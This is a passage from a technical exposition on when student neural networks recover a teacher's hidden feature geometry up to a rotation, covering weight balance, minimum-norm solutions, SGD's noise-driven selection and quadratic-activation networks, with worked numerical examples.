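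Balance is also sufficient to minimize the sum of squared weights among all networks whose weights have the product M. In a balanced network, each layer's squared weights add up to the trace of W1ᵀW1, which is the sum of the singular values of M. Every balanced network that computes M therefore has the same total, twice the sum of M's singular values.

| Network | W1W1ᵀ | W2ᵀW2 | W1ᵀW1 | Sum of squared weights |
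|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | diag(4, 1) | diag(4, 1) | diag(4, 1) | 10 |
| Student A | diag(1, 4) | diag(1, 4) | diag(4, 1) | 10 |
| Student B | diag(16, 1) | identity | diag(16, 1) | 19 |

The singular values of the map are 4 and 1, so the smallest possible sum of squared weights is 2 × (4 + 1) = 10. The teacher and student A both have this sum. On the first axis, student B's squared weights add up to 16 + 1 = 17, while the teacher's add up to 4 + 4 = 8, even though the weights multiply to 4 in both networks.

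### Does a useful property select the minimum-norm solutions?

Braun and colleagues prove that selecting for good generalisation doesn't single them out. Choosing the solutions to the training task with the lowest error on a second dataset can only change the product W2W1 along input directions that the training data didn't cover. We can still insert any invertible matrix and its inverse between the layers, so the error on new data gives no information about the geometry of the features.

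Robustness to noisy inputs doesn't select them either. If independent noise of variance σ² disturbs every input coordinate, the expected loss rises by σ²‖W2W1‖²/2. The least-squares solutions are exactly the solutions that minimise this increase, but their features are nearly arbitrary. In the running example, the teacher and both students have the same product W2W1, so they are equally sensitive to the noise.

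Noise in the weights has a different effect because it acts on each layer separately. An error in the readout multiplies the hidden features, so it does more damage when the features are large. An error in the first layer passes through the readout, so it does more damage when the readout weights are large. Braun and colleagues scale the noise variances in the two layers to simplify the result, which is an expected loss of

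(‖W1X‖² + ‖W2‖² + c) / 2P

for P training examples, where c is the same for all solutions. Only the minimum-representation-norm solutions minimise this. Unequal noise in the two layers would change the overall scale of their features, but not the shape. On the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), small noise of equal variance in every weight raises student B's expected loss 1.9 times as much as the teacher's, because the sums of squares are 19 and 10.

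If noise affects both inputs and weights, and the inputs are whitened, the minimum-norm solutions are again the only optimal ones. Without whitening, the best solution depends on the input statistics in a more complicated way. Braun and colleagues suggest that a need for robustness to noisy weights may help explain why brains and artificial networks often develop similar features. The theorem supports this only as a possibility, because it establishes which solutions are robust but not whether either kind of network has been under pressure to be robust.

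They also tested the idea in networks of ReLU neurons, which output the weighted sum of their inputs when it is positive and zero otherwise. They trained two-layer networks with 1,024 hidden neurons on 50,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, from eight random starts with small weights. In one demonstration, they changed a trained network until its hidden activations on 1,024 images resembled a picture of two elephants, without changing its predicted class for any training image. This is less striking than the elephant result in the linear network, because the predicted class depends only on which output is largest, so the outputs could change.

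For the noise tests, they altered the networks in four ways that leave the outputs on the training images exactly unchanged:

| Change to the trained ReLU network | Under input noise | Under weight noise |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by it | no extra harm | test error rises faster |
| Add neurons with random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights | no extra harm | test error rises faster |
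| Duplicate each neuron and halve the outgoing weights | no extra harm | test error rises faster, but the copies partly average out the noise |
| Add first-layer weights along directions absent from the training images | test error rises faster | no extra harm |

With almost no noise, none of the changes raised the test error. The pattern agrees with the linear theory. It shows that the networks trained from small weights were more robust than these particular altered versions of them, but not that the trained networks had the smallest possible norm.

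Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, have since made part of this more rigorous for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. They consider the family of all networks that can be turned into one another by known function-preserving changes, such as duplicating neurons or adding groups that cancel out. If the number P of test inputs is at most one more than the input dimension, then P(P − 1)/2 − 1 extra neurons are typically enough to bring the correlation between the network's Gram matrix and any chosen reference arbitrarily close to 1 or to −1. For 100 inputs, that is 4,949 extra neurons. Minimising the sum of squared weights removes this freedom if the smallest total is attainable without auxiliary neurons and certain matrices built from the neurons' incoming and outgoing weights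 are linearly independent. All the minimum-norm networks in the family then have the same Gram matrix, at every sufficient width. The result covers only networks within one family, and they do not claim that a family contains every network with the same function.

### How training produces balanced weights

The classification by Braun and colleagues doesn't depend on how a solution is found, so it doesn't establish whether training reaches the minimum-norm ones. The two standard ways to get balanced weights are starting training with weights near zero and using weight decay.

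The first route relies on a quantity conserved under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the product W2W1. Then W1 changes at the rate −W2ᵀG and W2 at the rate −GW1ᵀ. By the product rule, W1W1ᵀ and W2ᵀW2 both change at the rate −(W2ᵀGW1ᵀ + W1GᵀW2), so the imbalance C = W2ᵀW2 − W1W1ᵀ stays constant for any data and any differentiable loss on the outputs. *Noether* (2021) credits the first proof for fully linear networks to Arora and colleagues (2018), and an extension to networks with just one linear layer to Du and colleagues (2018).

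If the initial weights have size ε, the imbalance has size ε² both before and after training. Weights of about 0.1 give each hidden neuron an imbalance of about 0.01 per input or output, while the final W1ᵀW1 in the running example has entries of 4 and 1. The weights can't start at exactly zero, because both gradients are zero there. According to Wendin and Altafini, when the weights start near zero, the loss stays almost flat for long periods and drops sharply each time the network learns another singular value, from the largest to the smallest.

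Gradient flow can also lead to student B. On the first axis, the student has one weight a in the first layer and one weight b in the readout. Training must reach ab = 4, and gradient flow keeps b² − a² constant. Starting from a = b = 0.1, the weights end at a = b = 2, as in the teacher. Starting from a = √15 ≈ 3.87 and b = 0, they end at a = 4 and b = 1, as in student B. Both runs fit the data equally well, but the second keeps its initial imbalance of b² − a² = −15.

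Small initial weights are sufficient for near-balance but not necessary. In *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge*, Braun, Dominé and colleagues (2022) prove that exactly balanced initial weights of any size lead to W1ᵀW1 = VSVᵀ, given whitened inputs and some conditions on rank. They also trained networks to place living things in a hierarchy, starting from small random, large balanced or large random weights. The first two produced the same hidden similarities, although training was slow and stepwise from the small weights and fast from the large ones. Large random weights also learned quickly and reached the same function, but with different hidden similarities. The hidden geometry therefore depended on the balance of the initial weights, whose size mainly affected training speed.

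Zero imbalance isn't the only value that leaves just a rotation. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, study weights with C = λI for some number λ, a condition that gradient flow also preserves. Repeating the earlier calculation with K = W1ᵀW1 gives K² + λK = MᵀM. If M is invertible, this has exactly one positive definite solution, whose eigenvalues are

(−λ + √(λ² + 4σ²)) / 2

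for each singular value σ of M. For the running example, the solutions are:

| λ | Entries of W1ᵀW1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| −15 | 16.0 and 15.1 | 1.06 |
| 0 | 4 and 1 | 4 |
| 15 | 1.00 and 0.066 | 15.1 |

When λ is very negative, the first layer has most of the weight and the features nearly keep the geometry of the inputs. When λ is very positive, the features have nearly the geometry of the outputs, for which the ratio is 16. Students therefore agree up to a rotation if they start with the same λ, but not otherwise. This matters in practice because a common random initialisation approaches C = λI in very wide networks, as Dominé and colleagues show. For small λ, each eigenvalue is about σ − λ/2, so the imbalance must be small compared with even the weakest singular value.

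Weight decay, the second route, removes an existing imbalance. Wendin and Altafini add a penalty of γ/2 times the sum of squared weights to the loss, which adds −γW1 and −γW2 to the rates of change of W1 and W2. The imbalance C then satisfies dC/dt = −2γC, so after training time t it has been multiplied by e^(−2γt). With γ = 0.01, it falls to a thousandth of its initial value by t ≈ 345, about 3,450 steps at a learning rate of 0.1.

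The penalty also changes the learned function slightly. With whitened inputs and squared error, it lowers every singular value of the learned map by γ and sets any smaller than γ to zero. At γ = 0.1, a student in the running example would learn diag(3.9, 0.9), with W1ᵀW1 = diag(3.9, 0.9). If we turn off weight decay once the weights are balanced, gradient flow can finish fitting the data while preserving the balance.

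*Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021) points out that the conservation law holds only approximately with finite steps. A step of size η changes C by η²(W1GᵀGW1ᵀ − W2ᵀGGᵀW2), because the terms proportional to η cancel. The total drift over a fixed training time therefore shrinks in proportion to the step size. Random mini-batches add noise to the gradient, and the next section covers how that noise affects the features.

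Neither route favours a particular rotation. Wendin and Altafini show that rotating the hidden layer of the initial weights rotates the whole gradient-flow path in the same way, so the random starting weights determine which rotation a student ends up with. Even when two students' features have exactly the right geometry, a linear decoder fitted to one student's features will generally fail on the other's until someone finds the rotation between them.

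### The teacher must be balanced too

These results explain why students match one another. For them to match the teacher too, the teacher's weights must also be balanced.

Suppose again that student B is the teacher. Its students receive the same training data as the original teacher's students, so those that minimise the sum of squared weights still end up with W1ᵀW1 = diag(4, 1), while student B has diag(16, 1). Each of these students differs from the teacher in the same way, so training more of them and checking that they agree would not reveal the mismatch.

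No training rule that uses only outputs can solve this in general. Such a rule must treat the original teacher and student B the same way when either is used as the teacher, so if its students always match one, they never match the other. Any theorem that a student recovers its teacher's geometry from outputs alone must therefore assume something about the teacher's weights.

When a student minimises the weight norm, its hidden features match the teacher's up to an orthogonal transformation exactly when the teacher is balanced, at least if M is invertible and the widths are equal. A balanced teacher has W1ᵀW1 = (MᵀM)^(1/2), the same as the student's. Conversely, if the teacher has this W1ᵀW1, then W1ᵀ(W2ᵀW2)W1 = MᵀM = W1ᵀ(W1W1ᵀ)W1. Cancelling the invertible factors W1ᵀ and W1 gives W2ᵀW2 = W1W1ᵀ, which is the balance condition.

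The condition on the teacher changes if the student is selected in another way. Students that minimise the representation norm match a teacher with W2ᵀW2 = W1XXᵀW1ᵀ, which depends on the training inputs. The original teacher fails this condition on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 4), where its features have lengths 2 and 4 while the student's both have length 2. Students that start with imbalance C = λI need a teacher with the same λ. Student B cannot be that teacher for any λ, because its imbalance, diag(−15, 0), is not a multiple of the identity.

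Whether the features match also depends on the student's depth. In a linear network with L layers of weights, if every consecutive pair is balanced, the same calculation gives W1ᵀW1 = (MᵀM)^(1/L). A balanced three-layer student of the original teacher would have W1ᵀW1 = diag(2.52, 1) at its first hidden layer and (W2W1)ᵀ(W2W1) = diag(6.35, 1) at its second. Neither equals the teacher's diag(4, 1), but a balanced four-layer student would match the teacher at its second hidden layer, halfway through the network.

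Whether balance is a reasonable assumption depends on where the teacher came from. A linear teacher trained from small weights, or for long enough with weight decay, will be nearly balanced. A teacher with randomly drawn weights, as in statistical physics work, generally won't be. An exception is a random teacher whose two layers have the same overall scale and whose hidden layer is much narrower than its input and output. Its hidden neurons' weight vectors are nearly orthogonal and similar in length, which makes it close to balanced. Anyone with a linear teacher's weights can check by comparing W2ᵀW2 with W1W1ᵀ, but this is impossible when the teacher is an unknown process behind a dataset.

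## Does stochastic gradient descent select features that agree up to a rotation?

A student's initial imbalance stays exactly constant only under gradient flow. Real training takes finite steps and usually estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Both the finite steps and the random batches let the imbalance drift.

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, argue that this drift leads linear networks to features that agree up to a rotation and a common scale, without weight decay or small initial weights. The platonic representation hypothesis is that large models trained on different data develop similar features. The paper explains and expands a theorem from Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*.

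### Why SGD favours small gradients

Let g be the gradient of the loss L and H the matrix of its second derivatives. If gradient flow runs for a time η, the weights move by −ηg + (η²/2)Hg, plus smaller terms. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η moves them by only −ηg. Barrett and Dherin (2021) showed that gradient flow on a slightly different loss, L + (η/4)‖g‖², approximates the step more closely. The extra term has gradient (η/2)Hg, so over a time η it moves the weights by about −(η²/2)Hg, which cancels the second-order term. Finite steps therefore act roughly like a penalty on large gradients.

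In SGD each batch has its own gradient g, so the penalty is the average of (η/4)‖g‖² over batches. If the network fits as well as possible, the average gradient is zero and only the random variation between batches contributes. For batches of B independent examples, the penalty is (η/4B) E‖∇ℓ‖², where ℓ is the loss on one example and E denotes the average over examples. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang call this the entropic term, by analogy with forces in physics that come from random motion. The term is small, so the ordinary loss determines which function the network learns, and the entropic term only determines which of the weights that compute this function SGD selects.

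Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, show this with a network that multiplies a single input by two weights, a and b, and learns from targets equal to the input plus noise. All weights with ab = 1 fit equally well. On that curve, the expected squared gradient is 4(a² + b²), which is smallest at a = b = 1 and a = b = −1. In their runs, SGD quickly reached the curve and then drifted slowly along it to one of these two points. Gradient flow would have stopped where it first met the curve.

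### What the theorem assumes

Let the targets be y = Vx + ε, where V is a fixed matrix and ε is noise. Each network has any number of trainable linear layers between two fixed invertible matrices, which stand in for the rest of a larger network. Each network receives Zx as input, where Z is an invertible matrix. The two networks may differ in Z, their fixed invertible matrices, their widths and their number of layers.

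The theorem concludes that any two hidden layers, in the same network or in different ones, have features that differ only by a rotation and a scale factor (or an isometry and a scale factor if their widths differ). It assumes that:

- every layer is at least as wide as the rank of V, so that both networks can compute V exactly
- the noise has zero mean, is independent of x, and has a covariance matrix Σε of full rank, so that it affects every direction of the output
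- both networks learn from the same underlying x and y
- each network is at a global minimum of the loss plus a small multiple of the expected squared gradient, in the limit where that multiple goes to zero.

The last assumption is that training each network ends at weights with the smallest expected squared gradient among all weights that compute V. The theorem does not prove that SGD reaches such weights. The features match on every input if the input covariance Σx is also invertible. Otherwise they match only along directions that occur in the data.

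### The proof

Let Wi and Wi+1 be two adjacent trainable layers, P the product of everything before them, including Z, and N the product of everything after them. A perfect fit then means NWi+1WiP = V.

As in the previous section, we can replace Wi by QWi and Wi+1 by Wi+1Q⁻¹ without changing the output. The gradients for these two layers change in opposite ways, while those for the other layers stay the same. For example, if we double a neuron's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones, the gradient for the incoming weights halves and the gradient for the outgoing weights doubles.

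Suppose the gradients for a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have expected squared norms p and q. If we multiply the incoming weights by s and divide the outgoing weights by s, the sum of the expected squared norms becomes p/s² + qs². This sum has a single minimum, at s⁴ = p/q, where the two terms are equal. So when the total over all neurons is smallest, each neuron's incoming and outgoing gradients have the same expected squared norm.

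Ziyin and Chuang apply the same argument to stretches along every direction of the hidden layer, not just along single neurons. They set Q = e^(λT) for a symmetric matrix T, and the total squared gradient is a convex function of λ. Its derivative must be zero at the minimum for every choice of T, which gives

E[∇Wi ℓ (∇Wi ℓ)ᵀ] = E[(∇Wi+1 ℓ)ᵀ ∇Wi+1 ℓ].

Both sides are tables with a row and a column for each hidden neuron.

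At a perfect fit, the only error on an example is its noise ε. Apart from sign, the two gradients are 2(NWi+1)ᵀε(Px)ᵀ and 2Nᵀε(WiPx)ᵀ. Because ε is independent of x, each expectation splits into a part for the noise and a part for the inputs. The result is the balance equation

WiPΣxPᵀWiᵀ / tr(PΣxPᵀ) = Wi+1ᵀNᵀΣεNWi+1 / tr(NᵀΣεN).

The left side is proportional to the covariance of the hidden features, and the right side to the covariance of the errors that backpropagation passes back to them. In *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024) had already proposed that these two covariances generally tend to be proportional in trained networks, and found them strongly aligned in two fully connected layers of an image classifier.

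Now define F1 = WiP√Σx and F2 = √ΣεNWi+1. The two conditions become

F2F1 = √ΣεV√Σx and F2ᵀF2 = kF1F1ᵀ

for some positive number k. Apart from k, these are the equations of a balanced two-layer network that computes V̄ = √ΣεV√Σx. The calculation from the previous section gives V̄ᵀV̄ = F1ᵀF2ᵀF2F1 = k(F1ᵀF1)², which determines F1ᵀF1. If V̄ has singular value decomposition USYᵀ, the solutions are F1 = cR√S Yᵀ, where R is any matrix with RᵀR = I. The hidden features are therefore

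h(x) = cR√S Yᵀ Σx^(−1/2) x.

The fixed matrices, Z, the depth and the layer's position can affect only the number c and the free matrix R. The Gram matrices of any two hidden layers are therefore equal up to a positive factor, so by the Gram-matrix lemma, the layers' features agree up to a rotation and a positive factor.

The same formula explains why all hidden layers within one network agree. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang show that the interior layers are multiples of rotations on the directions the network uses, so they preserve angles and relative distances. Only the first and last layers stretch some of these directions more than others. Minimising the weight norm instead spreads this stretching evenly over all the layers.

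### The running example

Suppose the target is (4x1, x2), the inputs are uncorrelated with variances 1 and 4, and both outputs have independent noise of variance 1. A two-layer student with first layer diag(a1, a2) and readout diag(4/a1, 1/a2) has expected squared gradient

4[5(16/a1² + 1/a2²) + 2(a1² + 4a2²)],

where 5 is the total variance of the inputs and 2 that of the noise. It is smallest when a1⁴ = 40 and a2⁴ = 5/8, so the first layer is diag(2.51, 0.89). Its expected squared gradient is about 152, compared with 164 for the teacher and student A, and 200 for student B. The first feature's coefficient is 2.83 times the second's, whereas minimising the weight norm gives diag(2, 1) and a ratio of 2.

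Next, we rescale the second input before passing it to the student. The target stays the same, so the student has to learn a different matrix. The table gives the hidden features in terms of the original inputs, up to a rotation.

| What the student sees | Smallest expected gradient | Ratio | Smallest weight norm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x1, x2) | (2.51x1, 0.89x2) | 2.83 | (2x1, x2) | 2 |
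| (x1, x2/2) | (2x1, 0.71x2) | 2.83 | (2x1, 0.71x2) | 2.83 |
| (x1, 2x2) | (3.41x1, 1.21x2) | 2.83 | (2x1, 1.41x2) | 1.41 |

The smallest-gradient features change only in overall scale, as the theorem requires, while the minimum-norm features change shape each time. The two rules agree in the second row because halving x2 whitens the inputs and the noise is equal in both outputs. In that case the balance equation reduces to the ordinary balance between weights.

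### What breaks the agreement

Ziyin and Chuang list six conditions under which the result fails. Weight decay is the most relevant in practice, because most training uses it. They show that a network trained by gradient flow with a small weight penalty has hidden features that depend on Z and on the layer's position, so weight decay removes agreement across different versions of the inputs and across depths. This is consistent with the previous section, where minimum-norm students agreed up to a rotation, because those students all had the same depth and received the same inputs.

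If gradient noise and a weight penalty are both present, the network settles between the geometries that each would produce alone. Let γ be the coefficient of the sum of squared weights in the loss. In the first row of the table, the ratio falls from 2.83 to 2.63 when γ equals η/B and to 2.21 when γ is ten times η/B. With a learning rate of η = 0.1 and a batch size of B = 100, these values of γ are 0.001 and 0.01. Larger batches shift the result further towards the minimum-norm geometry because they reduce the gradient noise but not the weight penalty.

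Training by exact gradient flow also breaks the agreement, because it preserves the initial imbalance. Taking the learning rate to zero before training ends therefore gives a different result from the theorem's limit, in which training runs to the end at each learning rate before the rate goes to zero.

Transforming the targets also changes the geometry, although transforming the inputs does not. If we double the second output in the example, including its noise, the selected ratio falls from 2.83 to 1.41. When we rescale an input, the changes in the student's map and the input covariance cancel in √ΣεV√Σx, but scaling up an output increases both the map and the noise, so their effects reinforce each other. Ziyin and Chuang note that nobody had tested this prediction experimentally.

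The networks must also have finished learning. A student still near a saddle point, on a plateau between learning one singular value and the next, may have learned only the first axis of the running example. No rotation would then match its features to those of a fully trained student, although their similarity would still be positive.

If the two networks receive inputs that aren't invertible transformations of each other, the proof doesn't apply. For example, both networks might receive x, but each with an additional feature that the other doesn't receive. Ziyin and Chuang expect the learned features to differ unless the targets depend only on what the networks share.

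The sixth failure comes from instability. Gradient descent becomes unstable when the curvature of the loss in some direction exceeds about 2/η, and training often settles near this limit, called the edge of stability. The solution with the smallest expected gradient may lie beyond this limit. Consider a two-layer network that learns the identity map on two whitened inputs. By Ziyin, Xu and Chuang's formula, the selected solution has 2.3 times the total curvature of the flattest one if the noise variances in the two outputs are 1 and 0.01, and 18 times if they are 1 and 0.0001. A learning rate that is stable at the flattest solution may then be too large for training to reach the selected one.

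The proof also requires the noise to be independent of the inputs. If the student can't represent the target exactly, its remaining error depends on x, and the expectations in the proof no longer factor. Ziyin and Chuang acknowledge that, for this reason, the result does not hold for general nonlinear targets.

### A noiseless teacher leaves nothing to select

In the standard teacher-student set-up, the student can represent the teacher exactly and trains on the teacher's exact outputs. At a perfect fit, the error on every example is therefore zero, and so is every per-example gradient. The teacher, student A and student B all have an expected squared gradient of 0. The entropic term is the same for every perfect fit, so it does not push SGD from one to another.

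Errors during training cause some drift, which stops when the errors disappear. Along a single axis, with one weight a in the first layer and one weight b in the readout, an SGD step on one example multiplies b² − a² by exactly 1 − 4η²r²x², where r is the error on that example. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves the corresponding exponential decay for networks with one input, one output and any number of hidden neurons.

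The student from the previous section started with a = √15 and b = 0, so its imbalance b² − a² was −15, and it had to learn ab = 4. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with variance 1, the learning rate is 0.01 and each step uses one example. With label noise of variance 1, the imbalance shrinks by about 0.04% per step, and only 1% of it remains after roughly 11,500 steps. The weights end near a = b = 2, with some random fluctuation. Without noise, the student loses only about 6% of its imbalance before the errors vanish, and it stops near a = 3.9 and b = 1.0.

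The selection requires label noise, but the amount of noise affects only how fast the selection happens. Multiplying Σε by any positive number multiplies the expected squared gradient of every perfect fit by the same number, so the minimum stays in the same place. Training with noise of standard deviation 0.1 would select the same weights as training with noise of standard deviation 1, but would take about a hundred times as many steps.

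The noise must also affect every output direction. If only the second output in the running example is noisy, the expected squared gradient keeps falling as a1 shrinks towards zero and the matching readout weight grows without limit, so training has no minimum to reach.

Ziyin, Li and colleagues argue that solutions that fit every example perfectly are irrelevant to large language models, because these models train on far more text than they could fit exactly. This seems reasonable for natural text, where the next word is often uncertain. The argument doesn't apply to a student that learns from the exact outputs of a teacher it can represent, which can fit every example. This mechanism would then operate only if noise were added to the teacher's outputs. The alternative is to rely on weight decay or small initial weights.

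Research on a related model suggests the same thing. Arditi and colleagues describe work by Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023) on a two-layer linear network trained to reproduce its inputs, with no noise added to the targets. When training included a weight penalty, the hidden features kept drifting from one rotation to another as SGD sampled new inputs. This drift disappeared when the penalty was removed.

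### The selected geometry need not be the teacher's

As with minimum-norm students, matching the teacher requires a further condition. Here, the teacher's own layers must satisfy the balance equation, which for a two-layer teacher means W1ΣxW1ᵀ is proportional to W2ᵀΣεW2.

The original teacher satisfies this condition if the inputs are whitened and the noise is equal in both outputs. It fails the condition when the input variances are 1 and 4, where the students' ratio is 2.83 and the teacher's is 2. So whether the students match the teacher can depend on how the experimenter scaled the inputs, even when the teacher's function and weights stay the same.

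The answer also depends on the shape of the noise. With whitened inputs and noise variances of 16 and 1, the selected features are proportional to (4x1, x2), which is student B's geometry. If the noise variances are 1 and 16, the features are proportional to (x1, x2), and the factor of 4 is entirely in the readout.

When V is invertible and the inputs are whitened, every possible geometry can be produced by some noise covariance. For W1ᵀW1 to be proportional to a given positive definite matrix K, the formula for the features requires K to be proportional to (VᵀΣεV)^(1/2), which we can arrange by choosing Σε proportional to (V⁻¹)ᵀK²V⁻¹. Noise in the labels usually has nothing to do with the teacher's internal weights, so there is no general reason to expect the geometry it selects to be the teacher's. I think this limits inferring a teacher's features more seriously than any of the six failures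 above, because it remains even when every assumption of the theorem holds.

### Does SGD reach the predicted features?

The theorem replaces SGD with the minimum of an approximate loss. Ziyin, Li and colleagues model SGD more closely, as gradient flow with random noise. They prove that for each stretch between layers, the weights have exactly one balance point, possibly at infinity, and that the noise pushes them towards it. In their matrix factorisation experiments, SGD solutions agreed with the balance equation, while gradient descent from the same starting weights ended more than ten times further from satisfying it.

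*On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analyses individual SGD steps in a very wide linear network with one output. In the first phase, label noise makes the readout weights oscillate, which gradually shrinks the first-layer weights. In the second, the neurons line up with the single direction that matters for the target. The first phase takes time that scales as 1/(σ²η²) for noise variance σ², as in the one-axis example. However, the analysis of the second phase replaces SGD with ordinary gradient descent. A network with one output also has only one relevant feature direction, so there are no relative feature scales to compare. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) also cites work by Varre and colleagues (2024) in which noise appeared to make linear networks less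 dependent on their initial weights.

Arditi and colleagues tested the predicted geometry most directly, by training two-layer linear networks to copy 16 whitened inputs from noisy targets, with new examples at every step. With equal noise in every output, the theory predicts that the first layer is a rotation, and it was close to a rotation in 16 runs. With noise variances that differ across outputs, the theory predicts that the first layer's singular values are the fourth roots of those variances, and five runs followed this rule closely. In three-layer networks, the differences appeared only in the singular values of the first and last layers, while those of the middle layer were nearly equal, as predicted.

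Their paper also shows that the learned Gram matrices deviate from the predicted ones if the input and noise covariances don't commute (roughly, if their principal axes differ). This matters for the theorem because an arbitrary invertible Z will usually turn the axes of the inputs. The minimum of the approximate loss gives agreement across arbitrary versions of the inputs, but it isn't clear that SGD always achieves it. Arditi and colleagues say they have no proof of convergence and don't know in general when the approximation predicts SGD's solution.

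The result also depends on how the weights are written. Arditi and colleagues used networks with connections that add each layer's input to its output, so a layer with zero weights copies its input. Writing each weight matrix as a product of two trainable matrices did not change the set of functions the network could compute, but SGD then drove the products to zero, whatever the shape of the noise. Two students that compute the same function and train on the same noisy data can therefore learn different geometries if only one uses factored weights.

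Ziyin, Xu and Chuang tested agreement in less controlled settings. They trained two six-layer networks on MNIST, with the second network's inputs multiplied by a random matrix. The similarity of the two networks' Gram matrices became nearly perfect for every pair of hidden layers, in both linear and tanh networks. They trained both networks with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. According to their theory, Adam generally removes the freedom to rotate the hidden layer, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the agreement than for the proposed cause.

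They also trained two-layer ReLU and linear students with 100 hidden neurons on the outputs of a ReLU teacher, again randomly transforming one student's inputs. The agreement between students hardly depended on batch size and disappeared under strong weight decay. It followed the fall in the gradient term more closely than the fall in the loss. These results fit the theory, but the experiment compared the students only with each other, so it doesn't show whether either one had the teacher's features.

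Ziyin, Li and colleagues tested the linear theory on two-layer tanh networks trained to copy 40 inputs. The label noise was known, and its variance was five times as large in one output as in the others. After 10,000 iterations of SGD, the covariance of the hidden layer (before the tanh) looked much like the theory's prediction, while gradient descent produced a clearly different covariance. The balance equation can therefore be informative beyond linear networks, although no theorem guarantees it there.

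Large trained models are much further from perfect agreement. Ziyin and Chuang put their typical CKA at about 0.2, compared with 1 in the theorem, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, from EPFL's Brbic Lab, finds that most of the apparent global convergence disappears after correcting for model size. Ziyin and Chuang treat perfect agreement as an ideal case and look for what disturbs it. But scores this low might also occur if gradient noise played only a small part, so we can't tell from them how much of the similarity between real models comes from this mechanism.

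## In nonlinear networks, when is a rotation all that stays unknown, and when can single neurons be recovered?

The theorems for linear networks rely on weight decay, small initial weights or label noise to select one hidden geometry. In some nonlinear networks, the outputs alone determine the hidden geometry, and often the individual neurons as well.

### Squaring the neurons leaves exactly a rotation

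Consider a network with k hidden neurons that compute weighted sums w1·x, …, wk·x, and whose output is the sum of their squares. If W is the matrix with rows w1, …, wk, the output is

f(x) = (w1·x)² + … + (wk·x)² = xᵀWᵀWx.

The outputs determine every entry of S = WᵀW. If eᵢ is the i-th standard basis vector, then Sᵢᵢ = f(eᵢ) and Sᵢⱼ = (f(eᵢ + eⱼ) − f(eᵢ) − f(eⱼ))/2. A student with k neurons that matches the teacher on all inputs therefore has the same WᵀW, and by the Gram-matrix lemma its W is the teacher's W multiplied by a rotation. Every rotation of the teacher's W produces the same outputs, so the outputs can't determine which rotation the student has learned.

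The result needs no balance condition on the teacher or the student, because no second matrix can cancel a stretch of W the way one can in a linear network.

For example, suppose the teacher's neurons are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the student's are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The teacher's output is x1² + x2². The student's is

(0.6x1 + 0.8x2)² + (−0.8x1 + 0.6x2)² = x1² + x2²,

because the cross terms 0.96x1x2 and −0.96x1x2 cancel. Neither student neuron resembles a teacher neuron, but the two pairs of weighted sums have the same geometry.

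The two networks' features match up to a rotation only before the squaring. After it, the student's first neuron has the value 0.36x1² + 0.96x1x2 + 0.64x2². No weighted sum of the teacher's x1² and x2² contains an x1x2 term, so no linear map connects the two sets of squared features.

### Unequal readout weights

Now let the readout multiply the squares by fixed weights a1, …, ak, which form the diagonal of a diagonal matrix A. The outputs then determine WᵀAW. If the teacher's neurons are linearly independent, rotating them by Q leaves the output unchanged only if QᵀAQ = A, so Q can mix only neurons with equal readout weights. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a readout in which half the weights are 1 and half are −1, so each half can rotate separately. With 100 neurons, this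 reduces the free rotation parameters from 4,950 to 2,450. If all the readout weights differ, the only rotations left are sign flips.

This doesn't make the neurons recoverable, because unequal readout weights allow some stretches that equal ones rule out. Suppose the readout weights are 4 and 1. Neurons (1, 0) and (0, 1) give 4x1² + x2², and so do neurons (0.6, 0.4) and (−1.6, 0.6), whose lengths are 0.72 and 1.71 instead of 1. When all the readout weights are positive, the outputs determine, up to a rotation, the set of neurons after each is multiplied by the square root of its readout weight.

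Requiring the neurons to be orthonormal rules out these stretches. The neurons are then eigenvectors of WᵀAW and the readout weights are the eigenvalues, so if the readout weights are distinct, each neuron is determined up to its sign. Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues (2025) study such teachers in *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* and point out that assuming orthonormal neurons loses no generality, because an eigendecomposition can rewrite any other quadratic teacher in this form. So a student that finds the eigenvectors has found one description of the teacher's function, but the teacher's actual neurons may be different.

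They also prove that gradient flow finds these directions one at a time, starting with the one that has the largest readout weight. Finding a direction with readout weight λ takes time proportional to 1/λ. The student's readout weights are all equal, so its neurons can rotate freely. They therefore check whether each teacher direction lies in the span of the student's neurons, instead of comparing neurons in pairs.

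### How many examples recover the teacher's matrix

Each noiseless training example gives one linear equation for the entries of S. A symmetric d × d matrix has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries, so d(d + 1)/2 examples in general position are enough to determine S. For d = 1,000, that is 500,500 examples.

A teacher with fewer neurons than inputs needs fewer examples. Maillard, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples*, calculated the smallest number for a teacher with equal readout weights and random Gaussian weights, trained on Gaussian inputs. For n examples, d inputs and m = κd neurons, with all three very large, the best possible student reaches zero error once n/d² exceeds

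κ − κ²/2 if κ ≤ 1, and 1/2 if κ ≥ 1.

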